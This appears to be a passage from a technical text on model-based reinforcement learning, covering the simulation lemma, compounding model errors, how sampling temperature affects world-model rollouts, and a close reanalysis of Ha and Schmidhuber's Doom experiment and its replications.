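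*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that, from a Bayesian point of view, ordinary one-step prediction is optimal in theory, because single transitions contain all the information needed to learn the model and choose a policy. The mismatch arises when data and model capacity are limited, so some errors have to remain.

Singh's 2026 test used three versions of a small world model in the two-room environment, with 50 attempts for each result. The one-step errors are measured relative to a forecast that nothing moves.

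| One-step error | Goals reached, 25 frames ahead | Goals reached, 100 frames ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% |

Planning for near goals was better with more accurate models, but the least accurate model did best by far for distant goals. With the other two, the agent overshot distant goals so badly that on average it finished further away than an agent taking random actions. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three models, each trained once. The least accurate model also received one frame of history while the others received three, which may explain the result. Even so, choosing a model for distant goals by its one-step error would have meant rejecting the best of the three.

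*DRILL* (Kang, Luo et al., 2026) provides a larger test, with robot policies in five conventional simulators. Its method trains the policy for one step on imagined rollouts, then adjusts the world model so that the updated policy scores higher in the target simulator. Policies trained this way succeeded 72.5% of the time on average, against 59.4% with a world model trained to predict pixels, even though the new model's next-frame error was 17% higher. The comparison is a little uneven because the method uses 30 rollouts in the target simulator for every adjustment. A version without those rollouts reached 69.6%, also with a higher pixel error, so the extra access explains only a small part of the gain. Accuracy still has some value, since the method with the lowest pixel error in the comparison also beat the standard one, with 64.7%.

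The position paper *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) regards image-quality scores for video models as another case of the same mismatch. *World-in-World* (2025) tested video models by whether an agent using them completed its tasks. It found that good-looking output did not guarantee success, and that whether the video followed the agent's actions mattered more.

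### Errors that build up over a rollout

Suppose a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step. The chance that a rollout contains no errors is 0.99 raised to the number of steps, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. After the first error, the rollout may enter states unlike any in the log, where the error rate is probably well above 1%.

The damage this does depends on the environment. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a small push, but a pencil balanced on its tip falls. If each step shrinks the existing error by 10% and adds a new error of size e, the total never exceeds 10e. If each step enlarges it by 10% instead, the total after 100 steps is about 138,000e. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the error in the return that includes errors in a learned reward model. The bound is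 tighter when the learned dynamics, the reward model and the policy react less sharply to small changes in their inputs.

Kang and colleagues found that, with the standard pixel-trained model, success on a set of long tasks fell from 67.4% to 49.8% as they lengthened the imagined rollouts, up to 200 steps.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the score gap that builds up as the model's errors compound. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the tightest possible version.

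It measures model error by total variation distance. For two distributions p and p̂ over next states, this is

δ = ½ Σ |p(s) − p̂(s)|,

where the sum runs over all states. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. In the cart's case, the real probabilities after a fast move are 0.8 for upright and 0.2 for tipped, and the model has 0.9 and 0.1, so δ = ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Equivalently, δ is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place, and the remaining 1 − δ is the overlap between the two distributions.

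Suppose that δ is at most some fixed value for every state and action, that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model has the rewards right. Lobel and Parr show that each step preserves at least a share 1 − δ of the previous overlap, so after t steps the real and imagined distributions still overlap by at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. At most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ of the probability is in the wrong place, and misplaced probability can change the expected reward by at most 1. Adding up the discounted steps gives

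|virtual score − actual score| ≤ Σ γᵗ(1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ) = γδ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)).

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and δ = 0.01 allows a gap of about 50. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and the same δ allows a gap of only 0.83. The original lemma's bound is γδ/(1 − γ)², which is 99 in the first case. Raising δ to 0.02 in that case would give 198, which is above the highest possible return. The bound is too large because it adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after most of the probability has already been misplaced.

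The tight bound is a worst case, but an ordinary-looking one. Imagine a machine that earns 1 point per step and has a 1% chance per step of breaking for good, after which it earns nothing. A model that has never seen a breakdown predicts that the machine runs forever. Its predictions are 99% right at every step, yet it gives the machine a score of 100 when the actual score is about 50. (Lobel and Parr's own example has the breakdown in the model instead of in reality, which gives the same gap with the opposite sign.)

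The lemma has limited practical use. Its δ has to hold for every state and action, including those missing from the log, so a validation loss can't supply it. Total variation also treats a near miss as a complete miss. If a robot's gripper stops at 20.0 cm and the model predicts 20.1 cm, the two distributions don't overlap and δ is 1, although the error may not matter. Bounds based on distance and sensitivity, like the one from Timor and colleagues, are more informative for video and other continuous predictions.

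### Why more optimisation can lower the real score

Even if a bound holds for every policy's score gap, training can still choose the policy with the largest gap. Suppose the bound is 50 points. One policy has virtual and actual scores of 60. Another has an actual score of 20, but the model overrates it by 45 points, so its virtual score is 65. Both gaps are within the bound, but training chooses the second policy because its virtual score is higher. The planning loss is still at most twice the bound, but this guarantees little when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, because twice the bound is then 99.5 points out of 100.

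A wider search raises the real score along with the gap if the model's errors are equally large for all policies, as in the example where half of the winner's lead was real. But it can lower the real score if it reaches policies that the model predicts less accurately. Suppose one policy stays close to the recorded data and scores 600 both in reality and in the model. Other policies stray from the data. Each has a real score of 400, and their scores in the model have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 100. Training picks the policy with the highest score in the model.

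| Straying policies searched | Chance that training picks one | Average virtual score | Average actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 2% | 601 | 595 |
| 10 | 21% | 608 | 559 |
| 100 | 90% | 652 | 420 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 724 | 400 |

The virtual score rises with each row of the table while the actual score falls by a third overall, so an engineer who watched only the virtual score would see steady progress.

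A more flexible policy has a similar effect to a longer search, because a network that can represent more behaviours can also represent more that stray from the data. Levine and colleagues warn that expressive networks generally make offline learning more vulnerable to distribution shift. Limiting the policy, which is the remedy for planner overfitting, would help here if it ruled out policies that stray from the data.

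Longer rollouts make exploitation more likely because the model's errors compound. If compounding doubled the standard deviation of the errors to 200, a search that included only ten straying policies would pick one of them, with a real score of 400, 82% of the time instead of 21%.

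## What sampling temperature does to imagined rollouts

At each step of an imagined rollout, the model predicts a distribution over possible outcomes and samples one. Temperature, written τ, changes that distribution before sampling. A τ below 1 (cooling) makes the most likely outcomes even more likely, and a τ above 1 (heating) shifts probability toward unlikely ones. The model's parameters stay the same, so an engineer can change τ without collecting data or refitting the model.

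### The rule for a mixture of Gaussians

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, a longer account of their Doom and car-racing experiments, compress each frame of Doom into 64 numbers. For each number, the world model predicts the next value as a mixture of five Gaussians, or bell curves:

p(x) = Σₖ wₖ N(x; μₖ, σₖ²)

Here wₖ is the weight of curve k, μₖ its centre and σₖ² its variance, and the weights add up to 1. To sample, the program picks curve k with probability wₖ and draws a value from it. Suppose one of the numbers stays near 0 while a monster holds its fire and jumps to about 5 when a fireball appears. Two curves describe this well, one centred on 0 with weight 0.99 and one centred on 5 with weight 0.01.

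The network doesn't output the weights directly. It outputs a raw score ℓₖ for each curve, called a logit, and the weight is exp(ℓₖ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials (a formula called the softmax). Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, gave the temperature rule that the Doom model borrowed, for a network that draws sketches one pen stroke at a time:

ℓₖ → ℓₖ/τ and σₖ² → τσₖ².

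Since exp(ℓₖ/τ) is exp(ℓₖ) raised to the power 1/τ, and exp(ℓₖ) is proportional to wₖ, the new weights are

wₖ(τ) = wₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ wⱼ^(1/τ).

Changing the variance applies the same operation to a single bell curve. Raising the curve to the power 1/τ and rescaling it gives another bell curve with the same centre and τ times the variance, so the standard deviation is multiplied by √τ.

At τ = 1 the model samples from the distribution it learned. As τ approaches 0, the weight of the heaviest curve approaches 1 and its width approaches 0, so every sample falls at its centre. Ha and Eck call this centre the most likely point of the distribution, which isn't quite right, because a broad curve with weight 0.6 can have a lower peak than a narrow one with weight 0.4. As τ grows, the weights approach equality (20% each for five curves) and the variances grow without limit, until the samples no longer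 resemble anything in the log.

### Tokens, diffusion and flows

Many world models, like language models, predict discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary. These predictions have no variance to scale, so sampling at temperature τ means dividing the logits by τ before the softmax, as *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) describes for text.

Token models are unreliable in the tails of their distributions, where the unlikely tokens are. *GAIA-1* (2023) describes a driving simulator that builds each video frame from 576 tokens, with a vocabulary of 8,192. Always taking the most likely token produced videos stuck in a loop, while sampling from the full distribution sometimes drew a token from the tail and led the model into situations unlike its training data. If each draw had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing nonsense, 44% of frames would contain some. The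 designers therefore sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, which gave frames about as varied as real ones. However, the simulator can't produce any event that requires a token outside those 50.

This may be why the best temperature for a token model can be well below 1. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a model that generates extra trajectories for training policies. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the policies' success rate rose from 63.0% at τ = 0 to 69.8% at τ = 0.4, then fell to 59.6% at τ = 0.8. The paper suggests that samples at higher temperatures contained transitions that didn't fit the real dynamics and that the method's filter couldn't fully correct.

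Diffusion and flow models generate an image by transforming random noise, so they have no logits to divide by a temperature. A common substitute is to scale down the noise that the sampler adds at each step. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models*, tested this on a mixture of equally weighted bell curves and found that it favoured the central curves and tended to lose the others. Their own method rescales the network's estimate of the direction in which a sample becomes more probable. When the curves are well separated, this narrows or widens each one without changing its weight, so it reproduces only the variance half of Ha and Eck's rule. In a simulator that used this method, a danger with a probability of 1% would stay at about 1% at every setting, whereas scaling down the noise might remove it.

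In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) sample the next state by adding random noise, scaled by a predicted standard deviation, to a predicted mean. The natural temperature would multiply this noise by √τ. In one of their tasks, a doorway sends the agent to either of two places with equal probability, and the model's samples include both. With the noise at zero, every rollout with the same start and actions would be identical, so only one of the two destinations would appear. By contrast, in a mixture model with one component for each destination, equal weights stay equal at every τ above zero.

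### A danger that comes up once in a hundred steps

When there are only two possible outcomes, sampling at temperature τ raises the odds to the power 1/τ. Suppose the model correctly assigns a 1% chance to a fatal event at each step. The odds are 1 to 99, and at τ = 0.5 they become 1 to 9,801. The table assumes a policy that does nothing to avoid the event and earns 1 point for each step it begins, up to 100 steps.

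| τ | Chance per step | Chance within 100 steps | Virtual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 1% | 99.5 |
| 1 | 1% | 63% | 63 |
| 1.15 | 1.8% | 84% | 46 |
| 1.30 | 2.8% | 94% | 33 |

The actual score is 63 at every temperature, so lowering this accurate model's temperature creates a gap of 36 points, and raising it to 1.30 creates a gap of −30 points.

Temperature can also change which policy training selects. Suppose a careful policy avoids the event but earns only 0.8 points per step, for a score of 80. It scores higher than the careless policy in reality and at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.5 the careless policy appears to score 99.5, so training selects it and the real score is 17 points lower. Raising the temperature can cause the opposite mistake. If the careful policy earns only 0.5 points per step, it scores 50 and the careless policy is better in reality, but at τ = 1.15 training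 selects the careful one and the real score is 13 points lower. The score gap is zero in this case because the model scores the careful policy correctly.

Very low temperatures remove fairly common events as well as rare ones. Setting τ = 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so an outcome with a 20% chance falls to about one in a million. Ha and Schmidhuber found that at this setting the monsters in their simulated Doom never fired, whatever the agent did, and that policies trained in that simulation did worse in the real game than random play.

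The simulator counts the agent as dead only when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50%, regardless of temperature. This is equivalent to sampling death at τ = 0, so a predicted 1% chance of death never kills the agent. Raising the temperature affects only the next state, for example by making fireballs appear more often or move less predictably.

The figures in the table also depend on how the model splits probability among tokens. If the 1% were spread equally over ten tokens, with the other 99% on a single token, τ = 1.30 would raise their combined probability to 4.7% instead of 2.8%.

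### When the rare outcome is the good one

Raising the sampling temperature lowers a simulator's imagined scores only if the unlikely outcomes are bad. In the safe-or-risky example, the safe action gives a reward of 5, and the risky one gives 10 with a real probability of 0.3. A model that has this probability right values the risky action at 3 when τ = 1. At τ = 1.3, the chance of winning rises to 0.34 and the imagined value to 3.4, so the model now overestimates the risky action. Lowering the temperature to τ = 0.5 reduces the chance to 0.16.

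If the model incorrectly predicts a 0.6 chance of winning, the policy learns to take the risky action. Raising the temperature to τ = 1.3 lowers the predicted chance only to 0.58, and even a very large τ only brings it close to 0.5, where the two actions would tie. No temperature reverses the choice, because odds above 1 stay above 1 when raised to a positive power.

That result depends on the safe action having a reward of exactly 5. If the reward were 4, training in an accurate model would correctly favor the safe action at τ = 1. Above τ = 2.1, however, the simulated chance of winning would exceed 0.4 and training would switch to the risky action, so the higher temperature would have created an exploitable error in a model that had none. The same could happen in a robot task where the log contains few successes. If the model gives success a low probability after a clumsy grasp, a higher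 temperature raises that probability and makes clumsy grasps look better.

### Noise that breaks precise tricks

Widening the curves adds noise to ordinary outcomes, which is a separate effect from changing their weights. This noise penalises any behaviour that depends on precision. Suppose an exploit works only while some quantity stays within 1 unit of a target for 100 steps, and the model predicts that quantity with independent errors of standard deviation 0.4. The exploit works in 29% of rollouts at τ = 1, 14% at τ = 1.15 and 6% at τ = 1.3. A behaviour that tolerates an error of 2 units works in more than 99% of rollouts at all three temperatures.

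Raising the sampling temperature helps if the model's mistakes are narrow and the good policies have some room for error. But real skills such as threading a needle also need precision, and the added noise lowers their imagined scores for the same reason it lowers the scores of policies that exploit the model's mistakes.

Timor and colleagues show that reward noise with an average of zero leaves the expected policy update unchanged in REINFORCE, a standard training method. It only makes individual updates more variable, and more rollouts reduce that variability. Noise in the predicted state doesn't cancel out in this way. For example, a robot at the edge of a table gains nothing from an accidental step inwards but falls off if it steps outwards, so the noise lowers its average score and training moves it away from the edge.

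Roboticists had tested noise in hand-written simulators long before this. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved neural-network controllers for a small wheeled robot in a simulator with no noise, the noise they had measured on the real robot, or twice that. They ran each setting five times for each of two tasks, then scored out of 10 how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated one.

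| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking a light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers scored the runs by eye, with only five per setting, so the exact numbers don't mean much. The individual failures are more informative. Without noise, one controller learned to circle the room forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, and because the controller was blind on one side, it hit things. With double noise, a light-seeking controller came to depend on the noise. When it faced the light, its two sensor readings were just too weak to drive it forward, but random fluctuations in the simulator kept pushing them over the threshold. On the real robot, which had less noise, it jittered from side to side and barely advanced. A policy trained in a world model sampled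 at too high a temperature could learn to rely on the extra randomness in the same way.

### Many simulators or one noisy simulator

Domain randomisation is a related technique that varies the simulator itself. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images, each with random textures, lights and camera positions. The idea was that with enough variety, the real world would look like one more variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. Of the factors they tested, only random noise added to the images made no difference. The network didn't choose actions, but this result suggests that different kinds of randomness aren't interchangeable. For control, *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes training a policy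 to get the highest average score over many simulated environments.

A world model sampled at a higher temperature draws new random errors at each step, whereas a simulator with randomised friction can keep the same friction for a whole episode. If each push of an object is off by an independent error of about 1 mm, the errors partly cancel, and after 100 pushes the object is about 10 mm from its expected position. If the floor is slightly too slippery and every push is off by the same 1 mm, the object ends up 100 mm away. Independent noise almost never produces a drift that large, so a policy can do well in the higher-temperature model without ever having dealt with friction that is wrong in the same way at every step.

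Wellmer and Kwok (2021) similarly object in *Dropout's Dream Land* that raising a model's temperature makes it more uncertain but still gives only one environment. They trained car-racing policies entirely inside a learned simulator and tested them in the real game. Adding a little noise to the predicted state raised the average real score from 399 to 455, and adding much more cut it to 147. Their own method randomly switches off parts of the world model's network, which gives a slightly different simulator each time. It scored 625 when they switched off different parts at every step and 601 when they kept the same parts off for an episode, so lasting differences between simulators can't explain the improvement here. Scores also varied a lot between trials.

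### The policy's own temperature

A policy that samples its actions also has a temperature, and papers often use the word "temperature" for both this setting and the world model's. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which introduced the Minecraft agent Dreamer 4, describes rollouts in which the world model samples the next state and the policy samples the action. In the warehouse example, raising the policy's temperature would make the cart choose the speed it prefers less more often, but it wouldn't change how often a fast move tips the cart over.

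In language-model training, "temperature" usually refers to the policy's sampling temperature, and raising it mainly serves exploration. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a test of this early in a long training run. At a temperature of 0.6, both the reward and the score on a mathematics test deteriorated, while a higher temperature started with lower rewards but later overtook it. After training, lowering the temperature can help. Xu and colleagues made a robot policy's action choices slightly less random, and its average success rate rose from 81.7% to 82.8%. This gain was small, and they had picked the best setting for it.

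Random actions can also disrupt an exploit that needs precise control, so raising the policy's temperature can have the same effect as raising the world model's. But a policy in training can usually learn to act less randomly if randomness lowers its score, while it can't change the world model's temperature.

### One setting for every prediction

Ha and Schmidhuber describe temperature as controlling a trade-off "between realism and exploitability", but raising it can sometimes improve both. The cart's fitted model predicts that the cart tips over on 10% of fast moves, when the real figure is 20%. Setting τ = 1.58 corrects this exactly, which makes the model both more realistic and harder to exploit. However, choosing this τ requires knowing the real tipping rate, and it would also change every other prediction. If the model also contained a danger that it correctly put at 1%, τ = 1.58 would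 raise it to about 5%.

Raising the sampling temperature can do little about events missing from the log. If an engineer's log has ten fast moves and no tips, the model's tipping probability is zero, and it stays zero at any temperature because zero raised to any positive power is zero. A neural network would normally give tipping a tiny probability, but at τ = 1.3 a probability of one in a billion rises to only about one in eight million.

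Temperature changes the aleatoric randomness in a model's predictions but does not account for epistemic uncertainty. A 1% chance of danger becomes 2.8% at τ = 1.3 whether the network estimated it from 100,000 recorded transitions or guessed it in an unfamiliar state. Raising the temperature also has the least effect where a model is confidently wrong. If the model predicts a position with a standard deviation of 0.01 units and is off by a whole unit, τ = 1.3 widens the standard deviation only to 0.0114, so the policy still won't encounter anything close to the real outcome in training.

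## The Doom experiment and later tests of temperature

In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies in a learned simulator of Doom at five temperatures, then ran each policy in the actual game. As the temperature rose, the simulated score went from far above the real score to moderately above it, then fell below it. At the highest temperature, the two scores were almost equal.

The experiment used a Doom scenario named Take Cover. The agent stands on one side of a room while monsters on the other side shoot fireballs at it. It can move left, move right or stay put, and it earns 1 point for every time step it survives. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute of play, and an agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive episodes. Since the score is just survival time, the simulator only has to predict what happens next and whether the agent has died,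 without predicting rewards separately.

### Building the simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. A random policy survives about 210 steps on average, so they collected roughly two million frames, most of them from the first few hundred steps of an episode.

They then trained an image encoder that compresses each 64×64-pixel frame into 64 numbers. The encoder learns by reconstructing the frame from those numbers, which rewards visual detail whether or not it matters to the game. It reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls but often got the number of monsters wrong.

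The world model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory (1,024 numbers) from one step to the next. It uses this memory, the current frame's 64 numbers and the agent's action to predict the next frame's 64 numbers, each as a mixture of five Gaussians. It also predicts the probability of death, to which the simulator applies its 50% rule. The network learned to stop the agent at the walls and to keep several fireballs moving, each in its own direction.

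The policy is tiny by comparison. It multiplies each of its 1,088 inputs by a weight, adds the results and squashes the sum into a number between −1 and 1. Each third of that range stands for one of the three moves.

Ha and Schmidhuber found the 1,088 weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method. In each generation, it draws 64 sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each set by its average survival time over 16 imagined rollouts, and shifts the distribution towards the best sets. At τ = 1.15, survival times had a standard deviation of 546 steps, so each average had a standard error of about 137 steps. If all 64 candidates were equally good, the one with the highest score would appear about 320 steps better than it was. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore retested the leading candidate over 1,024 imagined rollouts every 25 generations and kept the candidate with the best retest.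 Retesting removes most of the luck from the scores, but it doesn't remove the model error because the rollouts are still imagined.

### Monsters that never fire

In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from shooting any fireballs in some rollouts. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving. Neither trick works in the actual game.

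The tricks are possible because each action is fed into the recurrent network and changes its memory, which affects the probability of the next fireball. If a pattern of movement puts the memory in a state where fireballs are unlikely, policies that move this way survive longer and the search keeps them. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually fail in the actual game because they visit states far from the training data. Random play would contain few long stretches of purposeful movement, so the network had little data on what follows them. The simulator also runs for up to 2,100 steps, ten times the length of a typical recorded episode.

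Another weakness, according to Ha and Schmidhuber, is that the policy can read the simulator's memory. Only 64 of the policy's 1,088 inputs describe the current frame, and the other 1,024 are the recurrent network's internal state. The paper compares this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory instead of just the screen. With this access, the policy could respond to a rising fireball probability before any fireball is visible by choosing the movement that lowers that probability.

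In the actual game, the same network runs alongside the policy and updates its memory from the real frames, so the policy gets the same kinds of input. But the memory only keeps track of the game, so changing it has no effect on what the monsters do.

A policy that saw only the frames could still exploit the simulator, since its actions would change the memory even if the policy couldn't read it. Access to the memory presumably makes exploits easier to find, but Ha and Schmidhuber didn't train a Doom policy without it, so their results don't show how much easier. Without that access, the policy would also have no record of earlier frames, and it couldn't tell from a single frame which way a fireball is moving.

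### Scores at five temperatures

| τ | Virtual score | Actual score | Score gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |

The ± figures are standard deviations across episodes, and each actual score is an average over 100 episodes. Each temperature has its own policy, trained and scored in the simulator at that temperature, so the rows differ both in how dangerous the simulator is and in what the policy has learned.

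At τ = 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, so almost any policy reaches the 2,100-step limit. A score of 2086 ± 140 is what 99 full-length episodes and one death around step 700 would give. Because nearly all policies tie, training has nothing to learn from and produces a more or less arbitrary policy, whereas with the disappearing fireballs it exploited a mistake in the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the τ = 0.10 policy as worse than random play. The difference is only 17 steps, about 1.4 standard errors if the random policy's score also comes from 100 episodes, so "no better than random" is safer. The scores at τ = 0.50 are almost the same, which suggests that fireballs were still very rare at that setting.

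At τ = 1.00 the simulator samples from the distribution it learned. The policy survives for 868 steps in the actual game, four times as long as random play and enough to solve the task, but the simulator overestimates its survival by 277 steps, or about a third. Some of this excess may come from the simulator being too easy for every policy, rather than from exploitation. For example, the 50% rule ignores all smaller chances of death. Ha and Schmidhuber give no simulator score for the random policy, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. A score of 280 steps, compared with 210 in the actual game, would mean that the simulator overestimates survival by a third even for a policy that never trained in it.

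The best actual score, 1,092, comes at τ = 1.15. The gap is negative at this temperature because the policy does better in the actual game than in the simulator where it trained. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that fireballs in the simulator can move less predictably at higher temperatures, and that the agent sometimes dies through bad luck. Their appendix reports a virtual score of 959 for the same policy over 1,024 rollouts, which would make the gap −133 instead of −174. A negative gap doesn't prove that the exploits have gone, because a policy could gain some steps from a trick and lose more to the added danger. The actual score is better evidence, since it is 224 steps higher than at τ = 1.00.

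At τ = 1.30 the gap is only −21, which is indistinguishable from zero with this many episodes, but the actual score is 339 steps lower than at τ = 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber say that the simulator becomes too difficult to learn in when the temperature is too high. The policy did learn something, since it still survives more than three times as long as random play. But an engineer who tuned the temperature until the imagined and actual scores agreed would have chosen this policy, which survives for almost a third less time than the best one.

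The policy from τ = 1.30 is also much more consistent. If an agent had the same small chance of dying at every step, the standard deviation of its survival time would be about as large as the average. This policy's standard deviation is 139 steps and its average is 753, so most episodes lasted about equally long. One standard deviation below the average is 614 steps for this policy and 536 for the one from τ = 1.15. Someone who cared more about bad episodes than about the average might therefore prefer the τ = 1.30 simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber also describe its policy as less risky.

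### One policy per temperature

The difference of 224 steps between τ = 1.00 and τ = 1.15 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from lucky episodes. However, the comparison uses only one policy per temperature, so the difference could partly reflect randomness in training. A second run at τ = 1.00 would have produced a different policy with a different actual score, and Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

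If the actual scores of policies trained at the same temperature had a standard deviation of even 100 steps, the standard error of the comparison between τ = 1.00 and τ = 1.15 would rise from 75 to 160, and the 224-step difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. The 672-step difference between τ = 0.50 and τ = 1.00 would still be more than four standard errors. So the table is strong evidence that very low temperatures ruin the policy, but much weaker evidence that 1.15 is better than 1.00.

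A toy version of the experiment, cybertronai's *world-models-vizdoom-dream*, gives some idea of how much results can vary between training runs. It replaces Doom with a 5×5 grid in which one fireball falls at a time and episodes last at most 60 steps. Five training runs with identical settings produced policies that survived for 25, 27, 29, 49 and 51 steps in the actual grid. Random play lasts about 23 steps, so three of the five runs gained very little from the simulator. The networks and the search were much smaller than in the Doom experiment, so Doom training may well be more stable. The write-up states that transfer collapses without added noise in the simulator, but it gives no scores for that case. It also mistakes the ±556 in the Doom results for variation between training runs. That figure is the spread across 100 episodes played by one policy.

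Choosing the temperature by its actual score also requires testing in the real environment. Running five policies for 100 episodes each is easy in a video game, but with robots or patients it could require much of the real-world testing that the learned simulator was meant to avoid. The virtual score can't replace these tests, since it is highest at τ = 0.10, where the policy is useless in the real game. The best actual score, 1,092, is also likely to be somewhat inflated because it is the highest of five noisy results, and the optimiser's curse applies to choosing temperatures as well as policies.

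The engineers could narrow the range without any new real episodes. The log already records how long random play lasts, so they could run the random policy in the simulator at several temperatures and find the one that gives the same survival time. That would correct the simulator's general level of danger, but the temperature might not be the best one for training, since Ha and Schmidhuber got their best result in a simulator harsher than the game.

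Ha and Schmidhuber never trained a policy in the actual Doom game, so their results also can't be used to calculate the planning loss, which is how far the score of 1,092 falls short of what the same small controller could have achieved there. Their only outside comparison is the best score on a public leaderboard, 820 ± 58.

Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing score of 906 is not evidence about the gap between imagined and real scores, because they trained that policy in the actual game. When Wellmer and Kwok trained car-racing policies entirely in a learned simulator, the standard version scored only 388 ± 157 in the actual game, even though their data was much better than random play. An expert policy with an average score of 885 had chosen 90% of the recorded actions.

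### Attempts to repeat the Doom result

The code Ha released trains the Doom policy at τ = 1.25, not 1.15. According to its instructions, the policy should average over 900 steps in the actual game. That average falls between the published scores for 1.15 and 1.30, so it fits the table. But it doesn't confirm a peak at 1.15, since the published policy from τ = 1.00 scored 868.

Wellmer rewrote Ha and Schmidhuber's system with newer software and reported both scores at τ = 1.00.

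| Version, τ = 1.00 | Virtual score | Actual score | Score gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| Wellmer's | 1465 ± 633 | 849 ± 499 | +616 |

The actual scores are almost identical, which makes this a good replication of the finding that a policy can learn to play Doom inside a learned simulator, but the gap between virtual and actual scores is more than twice as large. Wellmer lists three changes. His version decides whether the agent dies by a random draw instead of the 50% rule, drops a weighting that the original used in learning to predict death, and always trains the recurrent network on sequences from the start of an episode. The virtual score went up, even though random draws might be expected to make the simulator harsher, because even a small predicted chance of death would sometimes kill the agent. The other changes may have outweighed this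 effect, or the new policy may have found better exploits, but we can't tell which because all three changes were made at once. Two simulators built from the same design at the same temperature can differ by hundreds of steps in how much they overestimate a policy, so a temperature that suits one may not suit the other.

Adeel Mufti tried the higher temperature in a reimplementation for his master's project at the University of Edinburgh, described in the documentation of *ope worldmodels*. His policy, trained at τ = 1.15, survived for 680 ± 411 steps, well below the original 1,092 and not enough to solve the task. He stopped training early for lack of time, so this isn't a fair test of the original result. He also added noise to the starting frames and wrote his own connection to the game. Random play lasted 278 steps in his version, compared with 210 in the original. That difference is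 larger than chance would normally produce, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

Wellmer and Kwok state in a footnote that they could not reproduce the temperature results. They don't report their scores or the temperatures they tried, so the failure could mean anything from a slightly lower peak to no benefit at all. Still, the failure is a reason to treat the score of 1,092 as one good run rather than the expected result of setting τ to 1.15.

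Wellmer and Kwok also compare Doom policies trained in other learned simulators. A policy trained with their own method, which randomly switches off parts of the world model, scored 933 ± 552 without any change of temperature. Over 1,000 episodes, that is 84 steps better than the standard version's 849, or about 3.6 standard errors, although this too compares single policies. A policy trained in GameGAN scored 765 ± 482. GameGAN generates frames without giving them probabilities, and Wellmer and Kwok use it to illustrate that the temperature method is hard to apply to such simulators.

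### A lower optimum for generated training data

In *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a language model learns from recorded trajectories and generates more, and a policy then trains on both. The best temperature was 0.4, well below 1, for both robot-arm tasks and a simulated running robot. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

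| Temperature | Robot-arm tasks, success rate | Running robot, return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63.0 ± 1.1% | 897 ± 11 |
| 0.2 | 67.3 ± 1.3% | 917 ± 17 |
| 0.4 | 69.8 ± 1.7% | 938 ± 10 |
| 0.8 | 59.6 ± 2.2% | 875 ± 15 |

The paper's text describes temperature 0 as the worst setting, but its figures show that 0.8 was worse on both benchmarks. The experiments didn't include temperatures of 1 or higher. Repeated runs make this comparison more reliable than the Doom comparison, at least for the robot-arm tasks, where the drop from 0.4 to 0.8 is several times larger than the reported variation.

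This is compatible with the Doom result, where τ = 0.50 did very badly, because the two policies learn in very different ways. In Doom, training searches for whatever survives longest in the simulator, so added randomness can help by breaking the tricks this search finds. In the language-model method, the policy learns to imitate the actions in the trajectories it receives. It never acts inside the generated world or searches for a higher score there, so a higher temperature has far fewer exploits to break.

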